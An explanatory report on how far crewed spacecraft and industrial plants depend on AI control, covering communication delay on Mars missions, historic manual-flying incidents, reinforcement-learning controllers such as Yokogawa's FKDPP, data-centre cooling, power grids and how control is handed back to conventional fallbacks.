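Ground staff can do most of the work of an uncrewed probe's software because the probe can wait for instructions. A crewed spacecraft has less time because the people inside need air, pressure and cooling throughout the flight. Some faults therefore become dangerous within minutes or hours, and the ship cannot protect the crew by switching nearly everything off. Flight controllers respond to such faults almost at once when the ship is near Earth, but the radio delay would prevent this on the way to Mars.

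### Who controls a crewed spacecraft today

Autonomous systems handle most of the piloting on Orion, the capsule that carried four astronauts on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026. According to NASA, onboard software runs the big engine burns. Aerospace America notes that the Apollo capsules did not rely on automation to this extent, though Orion's crew can still fly by hand. Astronauts also carry out repairs, experiments and spacewalks.

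Mission control sends the International Space Station its commands, reads its telemetry (the measurements it sends down), follows the crew's work by video, and steps in when something looks wrong. Vera counts about 70 flight controllers over three daily shifts, who cover 22 specialities and have some 660 years of combined console experience. Parisi and colleagues put the number of experts at more than 80.

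The station has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. Alarms that call for immediate action by the crew or the ground are more common, at about 29 a year. A Mars mission would last about three years, so at the station's rate its crew would face about five urgent incidents. If these occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.7 × 3) ≈ 99.4 percent

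For a 30-day flight, the same formula gives about 13 percent. This agrees with Parisi and colleagues, who estimate the risk at more than 10 percent even for short missions. The station's rate is only a rough guide, because a Mars ship would be smaller, with fewer parts to fail, but could not receive spares on the way.

Written procedures cover only the start of such an incident. They are "one failure deep", as Vera puts it. If a second part breaks, or the fault differs from the one the procedure assumes, the controllers must work out their own response. They consider the time to effect, the next worst outcome, whether one cause could explain several alarms, and which other readings would confirm that cause.

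### A cooling failure replayed on the way to Mars

On 11 December 2013, a pump on the space station shut itself down because the fluid in one of the two main cooling loops had become too cold. This put about half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. According to *How Can 4 Astronauts Do the Jobs of 80 Experts?* (Parisi, McTigue et al., 2022), within minutes controllers began a procedure to restart the pump, while colleagues decided which equipment to switch off and which to move to backup cooling. They told the astronauts to carry on with their normal work.

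After half an hour the loop was still too cold, although the controllers had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely. Some of them tested the valve remotely while engineers searched its manufacturing and operating records, which existed only on Earth. They worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk. A failure in the other loop would have left the station with no cooling.

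The researchers then considered the same incident on a ship bound for Mars, 20 minutes from Earth by radio. Four astronauts would have to interpret more than 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking them, while the other two decided what to switch off. The crew would need to notice by about 30 minutes after the alarm that the restart had not warmed the loop, but the first reply from Earth could not arrive until 40 minutes. If controllers spotted the valve problem in telemetry sent at the 30-minute mark, their advice would arrive at about 70 minutes. They would not send commands to the valve themselves, because the ship's condition might have changed before the commands arrived.

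A wrong diagnosis could be as dangerous as a slow one. If the crew believed the valve had responded to its command, they might leave the pump running and circulate fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger, which could then leak ammonia. If they left the pump off, the equipment would overheat. In the researchers' timeline, which they call optimistic, the astronauts get everything right within two hours.

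Nobody has yet tested a real crew on this scenario with a Mars-length communication delay. The comparison does show that the station relied on conventional automation to detect the low temperature and stop the pump, and on people on Earth to work out why the loop stayed cold.

### Dividing the work among automation, crew and Earth

The tasks a crew must take over depend on the communication delay with Earth. Parisi and colleagues estimate the delay at which ground controllers would lose each ability. Their thresholds above three seconds are notional because no crew has flown a mission with a longer delay.

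| Round-trip delay | Where it applies | What passes from Earth to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Space station | Very little; the ground keeps nearly full command |
| About 3 seconds | Apollo missions at the Moon | Piloting and other work that needs immediate feedback |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Planned missions to the Moon | Catching mistakes during fast-moving work |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Part of the way to Mars | Some urgent decisions |
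| About 10 minutes or more | Mars, for most of the time | Running the ship from moment to moment and responding first to unexpected faults |

Even a few seconds of delay can matter. During an Apollo 16 moonwalk, controllers saw loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and asked the other to secure them before they caught on something. With a delay of six seconds each way, the warning might have come too late. Parisi and colleagues expect round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds on future lunar missions, because the ground network adds to the signal's travel time. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), a later NASA review, gives a one-way delay of 4 to 12 seconds.

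At Mars, contact can also stop altogether, and Vera expects blackouts of up to two weeks. To deal with this, NASA proposes what it calls Earth-independent operations. Onboard systems would automate as much as they safely can, the crew would handle urgent problems that the automation cannot solve, and controllers on Earth would manage everything that can wait.

In Vera's layered model of how a spacecraft responds to trouble, fault protection uses responses engineers loaded in advance, and controllers draw on knowledge held on Earth. This works on the station because controllers can take over as soon as the loaded responses run out. On a Mars mission, the crew have to take over instead, using their own judgement and onboard tools. Vera's list of tools includes physics-based models of the ship, Kalman filters (which combine a model's prediction with noisy measurements), rule-based AI and machine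 learning. An astronaut can supply evidence the sensors miss, such as an unusual noise or smell, and suggest explanations for the software to check.

Vera also wants the crew to be able to inhibit automation, which means preventing an automatic response from starting. They might need to if a response that protects one part of the ship would endanger another, or if a faulty sensor keeps triggering a response. Inhibiting a response also removes its protection, so the crew would have to know what it protects against and how long they could safely leave it off. SOHO's controllers lost their spacecraft after they switched off a working gyroscope because of a mistaken diagnosis.

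Vera lists these diagnostic tools and the means for crews to inhibit automation as gaps in current technology. In this plan, AI would mostly replace help from people on Earth. If the AI failed, conventional automation could keep the air and cooling systems running, but the crew would have to diagnose any new fault themselves or wait for help from Earth. Whether a Mars crew could do without AI therefore depends on how many urgent faults four people can diagnose on their own.

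### A Mars ship between crews

While astronauts are on Mars, the ship that brought them may wait in orbit with nobody aboard, and it has to remain fit to take them home. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 of the ship's subsystems and found that "dormancy" is a misleading word for this period, because most equipment keeps running much as before. The main exception is life support, since there is no crew on the ship.

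An empty ship has more time to deal with some faults, since a loss of oxygen, for example, cannot immediately harm anyone. But it has no crew to make repairs or do the work that astronauts do by hand on the space station, such as taking samples, finding leaks and handling many emergencies. People on the ground analyse nearly all of the station's sensor data, but an empty ship at Mars would not have a fast enough link to send all its data to Earth.

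The study measures the available time as "time to criticality", the period from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if no human intervenes. Designers can lengthen it with simpler connections between systems and more robust materials, as well as with automation. Badger and colleagues also call for an onboard vehicle system manager, a program that would assess the whole ship, respond to faults, plan activities and issue commands. The program would have to work across systems because a fault in one can affect another. A failed power unit, for instance, could stop a cooling pump.

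Some of the remaining choices are about hardware. Engineers could put a motor on every valve or send a robot to turn the valves that need it. They could install duplicate parts in advance or carry common spares for a robot to fit. A mobile robot could also take readings around the ship, which might cost less than putting fixed sensors everywhere. Engineers could also accept more risk and leave some repairs until the astronauts return and can enter the damaged ship in spacesuits, but this would work only if the ship were still reachable and repairable.

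### Tests of crews under signal delay

Researchers have tested crews under communication delays for about 20 years, mostly in laboratories and mock spacecraft. Karasinski and colleagues reviewed 52 experiments, but only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and measured the effect of delay itself. Two of those 15 covered the delays expected at the Moon.

Communication delay generally makes teamwork harder. In one simulated mission, four in five messages reached their destination when there was no delay, but only one in five did with a three-minute delay. In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, teams took longer to repair system failures under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. However, the results suggested that immediate contact may have led to more incorrect repairs, perhaps because it made it easier to act before thinking a problem through.

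A longer communication delay can be less stressful for ground teams. In field tests of simulated Mars exploration, support teams with a five-minute delay rushed to influence a spacewalk before the crew moved on. With a longer delay, they worked more calmly because they knew how little they could affect. In another set of simulations, crews had extra tools for working under delay. As the delay grew, their workload fell, but the flight controllers' workload rose.

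Training also helps. In two series of simulated missions, trained crews used communication rules that helped them keep track of separate conversations. They rated their exchanges with mission control about as highly on days with communication delays as on normal days, while untrained crews rated the delayed exchanges much lower. These ratings are the crews' opinions and do not show whether they would have repaired a failing ship correctly.

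Astronauts have also tried delayed communication on the space station. Kintz and Palinkas (2016), in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, studied three astronauts and 18 support staff as they completed ten tasks, four of them with a delay of 50 seconds each way. The delayed tasks were cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading a cargo ship, and replacing research equipment. None was an emergency, and telemetry was not delayed, so controllers could still watch the station in real time. The astronauts asked for harder tests, with complex or urgent tasks and frequent contact with the ground. Karasinski and colleagues report that, in the companion analysis, the astronauts and ground staff rated their well-being and communication lower under delay.

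In 2026 researchers were still studying how a Mars crew could work with the many teams supporting it from Earth. Project FUSION, a NASA-funded study, used a mock spacecraft in Houston to examine this (MSUToday, 2026). Karasinski and colleagues list the study of such multi-team systems as a research gap. Their interviews with crew members, researchers and operations staff also suggested that people overestimate their ability to handle communication delay.

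### Gemini 8, Apollo 11 and Starliner

Crews have taken manual control in emergencies before, with varying amounts of automation still working. On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 capsule with an uncrewed target vehicle called Agena. About half an hour later, the joined craft began to roll. The astronauts suspected Agena, which controllers had warned might malfunction, and separated from it. The capsule then spun faster because one of its own thrusters was stuck on and no longer had to turn Agena's mass as well.

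The spin approached one turn a second, and the astronauts risked passing out. Armstrong shut down the main thruster system and stopped the rotation with a separate set of thrusters intended for re-entry. He used a direct mode, in which his hand controller opened the thruster valves without automatic steering. The capsule was out of radio range when the trouble began, so the crew had to respond without help from the ground. The onboard computer still calculated the guidance for re-entry. The mission ended early because Armstrong had used much of the re-entry fuel.

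The crew and the computer shared the work of landing Apollo 11 on 20 July 1969. During the descent, the computer became overloaded and displayed several alarms, but it restarted, dropped less important tasks, and kept steering. The crew asked Houston about the first alarm, and within about half a minute of the alarm Houston told them they could continue. A Mars crew could not get such an answer from Earth before landing.

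Armstrong saw that the automatic approach was taking the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders, so he took control at about 150 metres and flew beyond it to a landing spot he chose himself. He set the lander's tilt and used a switch to adjust how fast it descended, while the computer still controlled the engine's thrust and kept the craft steady. If the computer had failed completely, he would probably have had to abandon the landing.

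On 6 June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner as it approached the space station on its first crewed flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA's investigation found the capsule could no longer move forward towards the station and had weaker control of pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* (2024) describes how Wilmore flew by hand while Williams test-fired four of the faulty thrusters. Engineers on the ground worked on the problem at the same time.

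Four of the five thrusters started working again, and the capsule docked more than an hour late, according to SpaceNews. NASA (2024) described the docking as autonomous. Wilmore had kept the capsule under control during the tests, but his hand controller could not supply the missing forward thrust, so the capsule could not dock until the thrusters recovered.

Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports about an hour of manual control on the approach and quotes Wilmore's praise for the handling, even with five thrusters offline. NASA later put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, partly because of the lost manoeuvrability. Both accounts can be true, because a capsule can respond precisely in the directions it can still move and yet be unable to dock. The investigators nevertheless approved of the decision to continue, since backing away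 for another attempt or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problem worse.

### Manual control through software

SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts since 2020, has no control stick. To fly it manually, an astronaut presses arrows on a touchscreen to turn or move the spacecraft. For each press, the flight software calculates which thrusters to fire and for how long, then commands them to fire. The astronaut can therefore override the software's choice of direction but still depends on software to control the thrusters.

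This kind of manual control protects against a poor navigation decision or a faulty docking sensor, but not against failure of the flight computers themselves, so Crew Dragon carries redundant computers. It also has physical buttons for some emergency commands. In the Apollo lander, an astronaut could push the hand controller all the way to its stop to fire the steering thrusters through wiring that bypassed the computer. Routing commands through software makes precise flying easier, because the pilot does not have to balance each thruster by hand, but it leaves fewer ways to fly after a computer failure.

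None of this requires a learned model. A manual mode on Crew Dragon or Orion would still be available if the owner removed AI from another part of the ship, as long as the conventional flight software still worked.

On Artemis II, astronauts tested Orion's manual control in space for the first time. NASA's human-rating rules require crewed vehicles to have manual control. About three hours after launch, the crew switched Orion to manual mode while mission control monitored the flight, according to NASA (2026). For about 70 minutes they flew around the rocket's discarded upper stage, using a target on it to practise for future dockings. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026) reports that they completed the planned manoeuvres.

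On 4 April, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew the capsule by hand for another 41 minutes, according to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026). They tried a thruster mode with six kinds of motion, covering rotation and movement in all directions, and a simpler mode with three. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that managers cancelled a last manual test planned for 8 April to keep the ship steady for a propulsion system test.

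The tests showed that astronauts could fly Orion by hand near another object and on the way to the Moon. However, these were planned demonstrations in which the crew could reach controllers by radio within seconds and did not have to recover from an unexpected failure. Crews taking over from an automated system also need more than piloting skill. In 1997, a cosmonaut aboard the Mir space station crashed a cargo ship into the station while steering it manually by remote control.

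### How much autonomy astronauts would accept

Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, invited 123 people in NASA's astronaut and analog-astronaut offices to take a survey on what they would want from AI on a long mission. Analog astronauts live in mock spacecraft on Earth for research. Twenty-seven people began the survey and 25 finished it. Most respondents were analog astronauts, and about 30 percent had flown in space.

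When asked about AI's role in decisions, 59 percent of respondents favoured working with it as a collaborator and 52 percent wanted people to lead with AI as a tool. Some presumably chose both, since the figures total more than 100 percent. Nobody chose fully autonomous AI. Across four scenarios, the most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, although the preferred level of autonomy varied with the task. Respondents would accept more risk from AI in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergencies. They also demanded greater reliability in more serious scenarios. In one scenario, 92 percent wanted the system to be error-free at least 99 percent of the time.

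Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But the respondents volunteered, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. All 27 people who answered rejected full autonomy, but even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with about one in ten of the invited group supporting it.

Nearly all respondents to the survey wanted a human override to be available at all times, but the survey did not test how well they would perform. In the most serious scenario, a micrometeorite has punctured the hull and air is escaping. An override would help there only if the crew could recognise a wrong decision by the AI and correct it before losing too much air.

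## AI in industrial process control

Operators of an industrial plant are better placed to do without AI control than the crew of a Mars ship. Their engineers and spare parts are usually on site or a short drive away, and most plants can shut down. Plants also used conventional automation for decades before learned models operated any valves. Where AI now controls equipment, it mostly does work that people once did by hand or that simpler software did less efficiently.

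### PID and advanced process control

Most control loops in a plant use PID, and a water tank shows how its three terms combine. Suppose the tank's level is 2 percentage points too low. The error has added up to 40 point-minutes since the last disturbance and is now shrinking by 1 point a minute. With P, I and D set to 2, 0.1 and 1, the controller opens the inlet valve by

2 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 − 1 × 1 = 7 percentage points

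An ordinary PID loop adjusts one valve based on one measurement, such as a liquid level. Its proportional term responds to the current gap between the measurement and its target, its integral term keeps growing until the gap closes, and its derivative term reduces the correction as the measurement approaches the target. The loop does not account for what other loops are doing. In a distillation tower, extra heat changes the liquid level, pressure and product purity together, so separate loops can work against each other.

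Advanced process control (APC) coordinates several loops with a mathematical model of the process. Its commonest form, model predictive control, looks for the series of moves that gives the lowest value of

sum of (predicted value − target)² + λ × sum of (size of each move)²

while keeping the predictions within set limits. A larger λ makes the controller gentler. The software carries out only the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation, often about once a minute. It usually sends setpoints to PID loops instead of moving valves itself, so if it stops, the PID loops can hold the last setpoints.

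According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control copes badly with several outside disturbances at once, and advanced process control (APC) copes badly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material or altered machinery. Experienced operators then switch off the automatic control and set the valves themselves. Yokogawa sells an AI controller for these situations.

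### Reinforcement learning as a controller

A reinforcement-learning controller has a policy, a rule that sets the action for each state of the process. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated processes for testing such controllers, describes how the process moves to a new state and returns a reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize reward over time.

Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) tested reinforcement learning on three real water tanks in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*. A pump sent water to the top tank, and the water flowed through the middle tank to the bottom one. The program had to hold the bottom tank's level at 30 percent by moving a valve at the top. This is difficult by hand because the bottom tank responds late.

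- **State:** six readings, namely the three levels, two flow rates and the valve's position.
- **Action:** move the valve by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points.
- **Reward:** 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|), which is 3 at the target and 0 when the tank is empty.

Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps of two seconds. The program updated its policy after every trial and stopped learning after 30 trials, or 6,000 valve decisions, which took about four hours. It then brought the level to within 5 percent of the target in 82 seconds. A PID controller overshot and needed 208 seconds.

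The program managed this only when it read the sensors four times per step. With one reading per step it never settled reliably, probably because a single reading does not show which way the water is moving. Although faster, the program also held the level less accurately than PID, averaging 31.4 percent against 29.96. The team had tuned the PID loop with a 1942 method known for causing overshoot, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed.

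A program learning to control a water tank can let it run dry 30 times without harm, but similar mistakes would be dangerous in a tower full of flammable hydrocarbons. Engineers therefore train programs for real plants in a simulator. This is safe and fast, but the program also learns any errors in the simulator.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, limits that a controller must never break, as a major challenge for this kind of process control. A reward can penalise high pressure, for example, but the program may still exceed the pressure limit if doing so earns a larger reward elsewhere. Engineers can enforce the limit with separate rules that restrict the program's actions.

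### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa developed the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

Dynamic policy programming discourages sudden changes of policy during training. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) sets out the method's equation, which in words is

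value of a state = highest average of [reward + γ × value of the next state − (1/η) × log(new probability ÷ old probability)]

The average covers the actions that the new policy might choose and the states that might follow. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is a penalty for departing from the old policy, and η sets its strength. If an update would raise the probability of opening a valve from 20 to 80 percent, the penalty is log 4 (about 1.4) divided by η each time the program opens the valve. One lucky trial is therefore unlikely to overturn what the program learned earlier, and learning stays stable with fewer trials.

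The kernel part uses results from similar states to estimate how good an action is in a new state, so the program can handle many sensor readings without having tried every combination. The water-tank program used both parts but controlled only one valve.

"Factorial" refers to dividing the decision among the valves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have nearly 9.8 million. With ten valves, a program that scores each valve's moves separately has only 50 options to learn, though it may miss moves that work well only in combination. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested an algorithm closely related to FKDPP, with a faster kernel calculation, on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. The algorithm learned a stable policy without any knowledge of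 the simulator's model.

Trade-press accounts can make FKDPP sound more independent than it is. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* describes it as learning from operating data in just 30 trials, instead of relying on a ready-made process model. The 30-trial figure comes from the water-tank experiment. For FKDPP's first chemical plant, engineers built a process model and trained the program in it.

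### The butadiene tower at ENEOS Materials

That plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, and belonged to the chemical company JSR until ENEOS took over its synthetic-rubber business in April 2022. One of its towers purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. If the liquid level in the tower swings, the product may become less pure. The more waste heat the tower can use from elsewhere, the less steam the plant has to supply. Rain or snow can suddenly cool the tower and disturb the process.

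Two valves control this balance. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff had tried and failed to automate them with the plant's central control system (DCS) and with APC, so operators still adjusted them by hand every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the company deliberately chose a job that still needed people and left alone the PID and APC loops that worked well.

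The project began in August 2020 and moved towards direct control in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the tower, and FKDPP learned to control it by trial and error.
2. They compared the program's choices with past operating records and with live data, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with them. If the engineers could not explain a choice or saw no clear energy saving, they returned to training.
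3. For six months the AI only advised. Operators reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
4. On 17 January 2022 the engineers closed the loop, and the AI began moving the valves itself, within limits set by fixed rules.

The AI then ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification, replacing about 3,360 rounds of manual adjustment. Operators watched throughout and could have stopped it. Several phoned a colleague during the test to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they would not have thought of. Apparently they were unsure whether they had the authority to stop it themselves, or whether an unfamiliar move was a mistake.

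After a maintenance shutdown, an improved version of the model took over in April 2022. Over the following year it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. Staff say it keeps the level within about 5 percent of its target. According to Sakura, by 2026 the AI had run the tower for more than four years without causing problems.

The best-known result is a 40 percent cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), this covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Neither company has given the amount in tonnes. If manual control used 100 tonnes for this purpose, the AI would use 60, and returning to manual control would raise consumption by two-thirds. The real increase might be smaller, because staff say they have learned new techniques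 from watching the AI.

Nearly all the published evidence comes from Yokogawa, its customer, or an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The accounts of maintenance are inconsistent. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model remained usable after modifications to the plant during a shutdown, but its later case study describes a new version after the shutdown. Staff are now building another version that they hope will hold the level to within 2 percent, and they plan to return to the present one if the new one performs worse than hoped. People therefore still have to maintain the model, even though it needs no operator from hour to hour.

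### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

At Aramco's Fadhili plant, several FKDPP agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such a unit, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then heats the liquid to drive these gases out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Too little amine or steam leaves the natural gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

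Aramco and Yokogawa's AI agents act directly on the process, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Engineers trained the agents in a simulator, connected them to the plant's existing control system and extended their control in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the project in detail in October 2025. A year later, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gave the same figures and still described them as preliminary.

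Fadhili is a more demanding test than the ENEOS tower because the AI controls the core of a unit essential to the plant. But the unit predates the agents, and the companies describe the agents' benefit as savings in materials and energy. Without the agents, the plant would probably cost more to run, but nothing published suggests that it would have to stop.

### Data-centre cooling

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its servers can overheat within minutes if cooling stops. Conventional controls run the pumps, fans and chillers. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a machine-learning model had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. People carried out the model's recommendations.

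Two years later the companies reported that AI was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent back the best settings that met its safety limits. The local control system checked these settings before applying them. Energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

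A site's savings depend on what the AI replaces. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes trials at two other facilities, run with the building-controls company Trane. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one and 13 percent at the other. Meta reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning had cut fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent at a pilot site.

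Google's program ran in the cloud, so a broken network connection could also have cut it off, which is more likely than a fault in the model. The local rules would still have cooled the servers. This fallback has to take over quickly, but it doesn't need a person to adjust the chillers.

### Power grids

Electricity supply on a grid must match demand from second to second. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at once, too fast for people to correct by hand. Conventional controllers on other generators respond within seconds, and central software then adjusts the generators' output every few seconds. Operators handle slower problems, such as moving power away from an overloaded line.

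Power grid operators use learned models mainly for advice. The models forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and the operators decide how much generation to keep ready. Learned controllers have made less progress. Since 2019, the French grid company RTE has held competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid running by changing its connections. In 2020, Diao, Shi and colleagues described a prototype installed in the control centre of the power company in China's Jiangsu province. It took data from the company's energy management system every five minutes and could work out in under a second how to correct voltages and reduce losses. The published tests used snapshots of the real grid, which is still some way from letting the program switch equipment unsupervised.

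A power grid that lost its machine-learning forecasts would still run, but operators would have to use older forecasting methods and keep more power stations in reserve, at a higher cost. However, if the conventional frequency controls failed everywhere at once, the grid could collapse before anyone diagnosed the problem.

### Language models in the control room

In March 2026 Bryan DeBois of RoviSys, a company that installs industrial control systems, advised plants not to use language models for operations. Such models can invent facts and give different answers to the same question, and a wrong answer could kill somebody. "We need to keep it away from the plant floor for now," DeBois said in Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026). RoviSys sells controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing them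 from language models, but it is cautious with them too. The controllers show their advice on a screen beside the operator's normal display, and they hand control back when, for instance, they encounter a product they were not trained on.

Industrial plants also use language models for tasks other than directly controlling equipment. The Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California has used one since late 2024 to search its technical documents, and Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for factory controllers. Staff who lost these tools would have to search documents or write code themselves, which takes longer but does not interrupt production. A mistake in the drafted code could still reach the equipment if an engineer missed it.

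Evonik, a German chemical company, is working with Siemens on a wider system that includes AI agents. New functions will first observe and advise, then move to closed-loop control within safety limits, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* ENEOS followed the same order. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, by contrast, language models changed setpoints themselves, with mixed results.

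### How deep the dependence goes

Industry surveys can overstate how much plants depend on AI. Schneider Electric asked 400 executives in energy and chemicals to rate their companies' autonomy on a scale that runs to 5, and the average was 3.52. Ordinary PID loops count as level 2. A plant reaches level 3 if its automation can correct defined faults within programmed limits, and level 4 if it can make some decisions itself, such as switching to a standby pump when another fails. Conventional software can do all of this. The executives were also rating their own companies, and one software supplier told Chemical Processing that many of its customers still work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

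The uses described above would mostly lose efficiency if the AI stopped. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each site worked before the AI or from the fallback it has kept.

| Use | Does the AI act or advise? | Latest reported status | What would take over | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS butadiene tower | Acts on two valves | Routine use for more than four years | Operators, through the DCS | Steam savings and operators' time |
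| Fadhili gas plant | Acts | Running, with preliminary results | The plant's existing controls and operators | Amine, steam and electricity savings |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Acts | Direct control at several sites, reported in 2018 | Local conventional controls | Energy savings |
| Power grids | Mostly advises | Forecasts in regular use, learned controllers in tests | Older forecasts, operators and conventional controls | Higher reserve costs |
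| Language models in plants | Mostly advise, search or draft | In use for documents and code | Staff | Time |

None of these sites is known to need a learned model to run, but all of them need conventional automation. If the AI at the ENEOS tower stopped, operators would have to adjust two valves themselves. If the distributed control system (DCS) also stopped, they would lose the screens and control loops for the whole process, and shutting down would probably be the sensible response.

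This could change as companies add more AI controllers. One tower needs four rounds of adjustment an hour, but twenty would need 80, more than one a minute. If a shared fault or a supplier's decision disabled all twenty controllers, a crew that could easily run one tower by hand would be too small to run all of them, and the plant might have to slow down or stop some units. A new plant could become dependent sooner if its designers relied on AI to justify smaller buffer tanks or a smaller crew, because it would have no earlier way of working to go back to.

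ENEOS staff already want to try the AI on the next stage of rubber production, and Yokogawa has made it easier to install. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced CENTUM R7.02, a version of its control system that includes AI control. According to Le Fil IA, the AI runs as a block inside the controller that handles the PID loops, and operators monitor it much as they monitor those loops. The plant doesn't need a separate computer for the AI, but if the controller fails and no backup takes over, the AI and the conventional loops could stop together.

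## How control passes from an AI system to a fallback

A fallback helps only if people or equipment switch to it in time, even when it runs in the same controller as the AI, as in Yokogawa's newest system. In a complete handover, people or equipment detect a problem, decide to switch, transfer control, stabilise the process and later return control to the AI.

### The steps of a handover

An ordinary sensor can detect a fault in an AI controller if the fault moves a physical quantity towards its limit. It is harder to detect that the AI has met conditions outside the range engineers trained and tested it on, because every reading may still look normal. Programs called watchdogs try to detect this. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a watchdog named BetterNet, which reads the signals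 inside a neural network and estimates how likely the network is to meet its requirements.

Researchers applied BetterNet, a watchdog that predicts missed requirements, to data from a small satellite that a neural network was steering in orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet's estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor strayed too far from the target at about 1,250 seconds. But the sensor strayed because the network was correctly turning it away from the Sun. Switching controllers at 900 seconds would have replaced a network that was about to respond correctly. A watchdog can correctly predict a missed requirement even when no other controller would do better.

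Watchdogs can also miss failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that limiting a monitor's false alarms on successful runs does not guarantee that it will detect failed ones. Raising the alarm threshold to avoid interruptions can hide a decline in safety.

Engineers need to set the rule for switching in advance, since there may be no time to discuss it. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes one for a simulated paper mill, where the controller must keep the paper's weight within 2 percent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 percent. A certifying program either approves the learned controller or leaves the mill to a conventional one. By default, the program has at most a 10 percent chance of approving a controller that then falls short. This guarantee applies only to a mix of 70 percent normal and 30 percent stressful scenarios. That risk may be acceptable when the result is spoiled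 paper, but it would be far too high for a reactor.

The transfer itself can disturb the process. For example, an AI may be holding a valve 55 percent open when an idle PID controller takes over. If the controller's error is 1 point, its proportional gain is 2 and its integral term is still zero, it calculates an opening of 2 percent and abruptly closes the valve almost completely. To avoid this, engineers use bumpless transfer, in which the idle controller tracks the valve's actual position and sets its integral term to 53, so that its first output is also 55 percent.

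InnoCube's software could also jolt the satellite by switching off a fast-spinning reaction wheel, which would pass its spin to the satellite as it slowed down. Djebko and colleagues therefore limited the wheels to 1,500 revolutions a minute on two axes and 700 on the third, although the simulator used in training allowed about 16,400. Based on their figures for the satellite's mass distribution, a wheel at its limit could turn the satellite at about 12 degrees a second on the first two axes and 24 on the third, which is above the Safety Cage's limit of 20.

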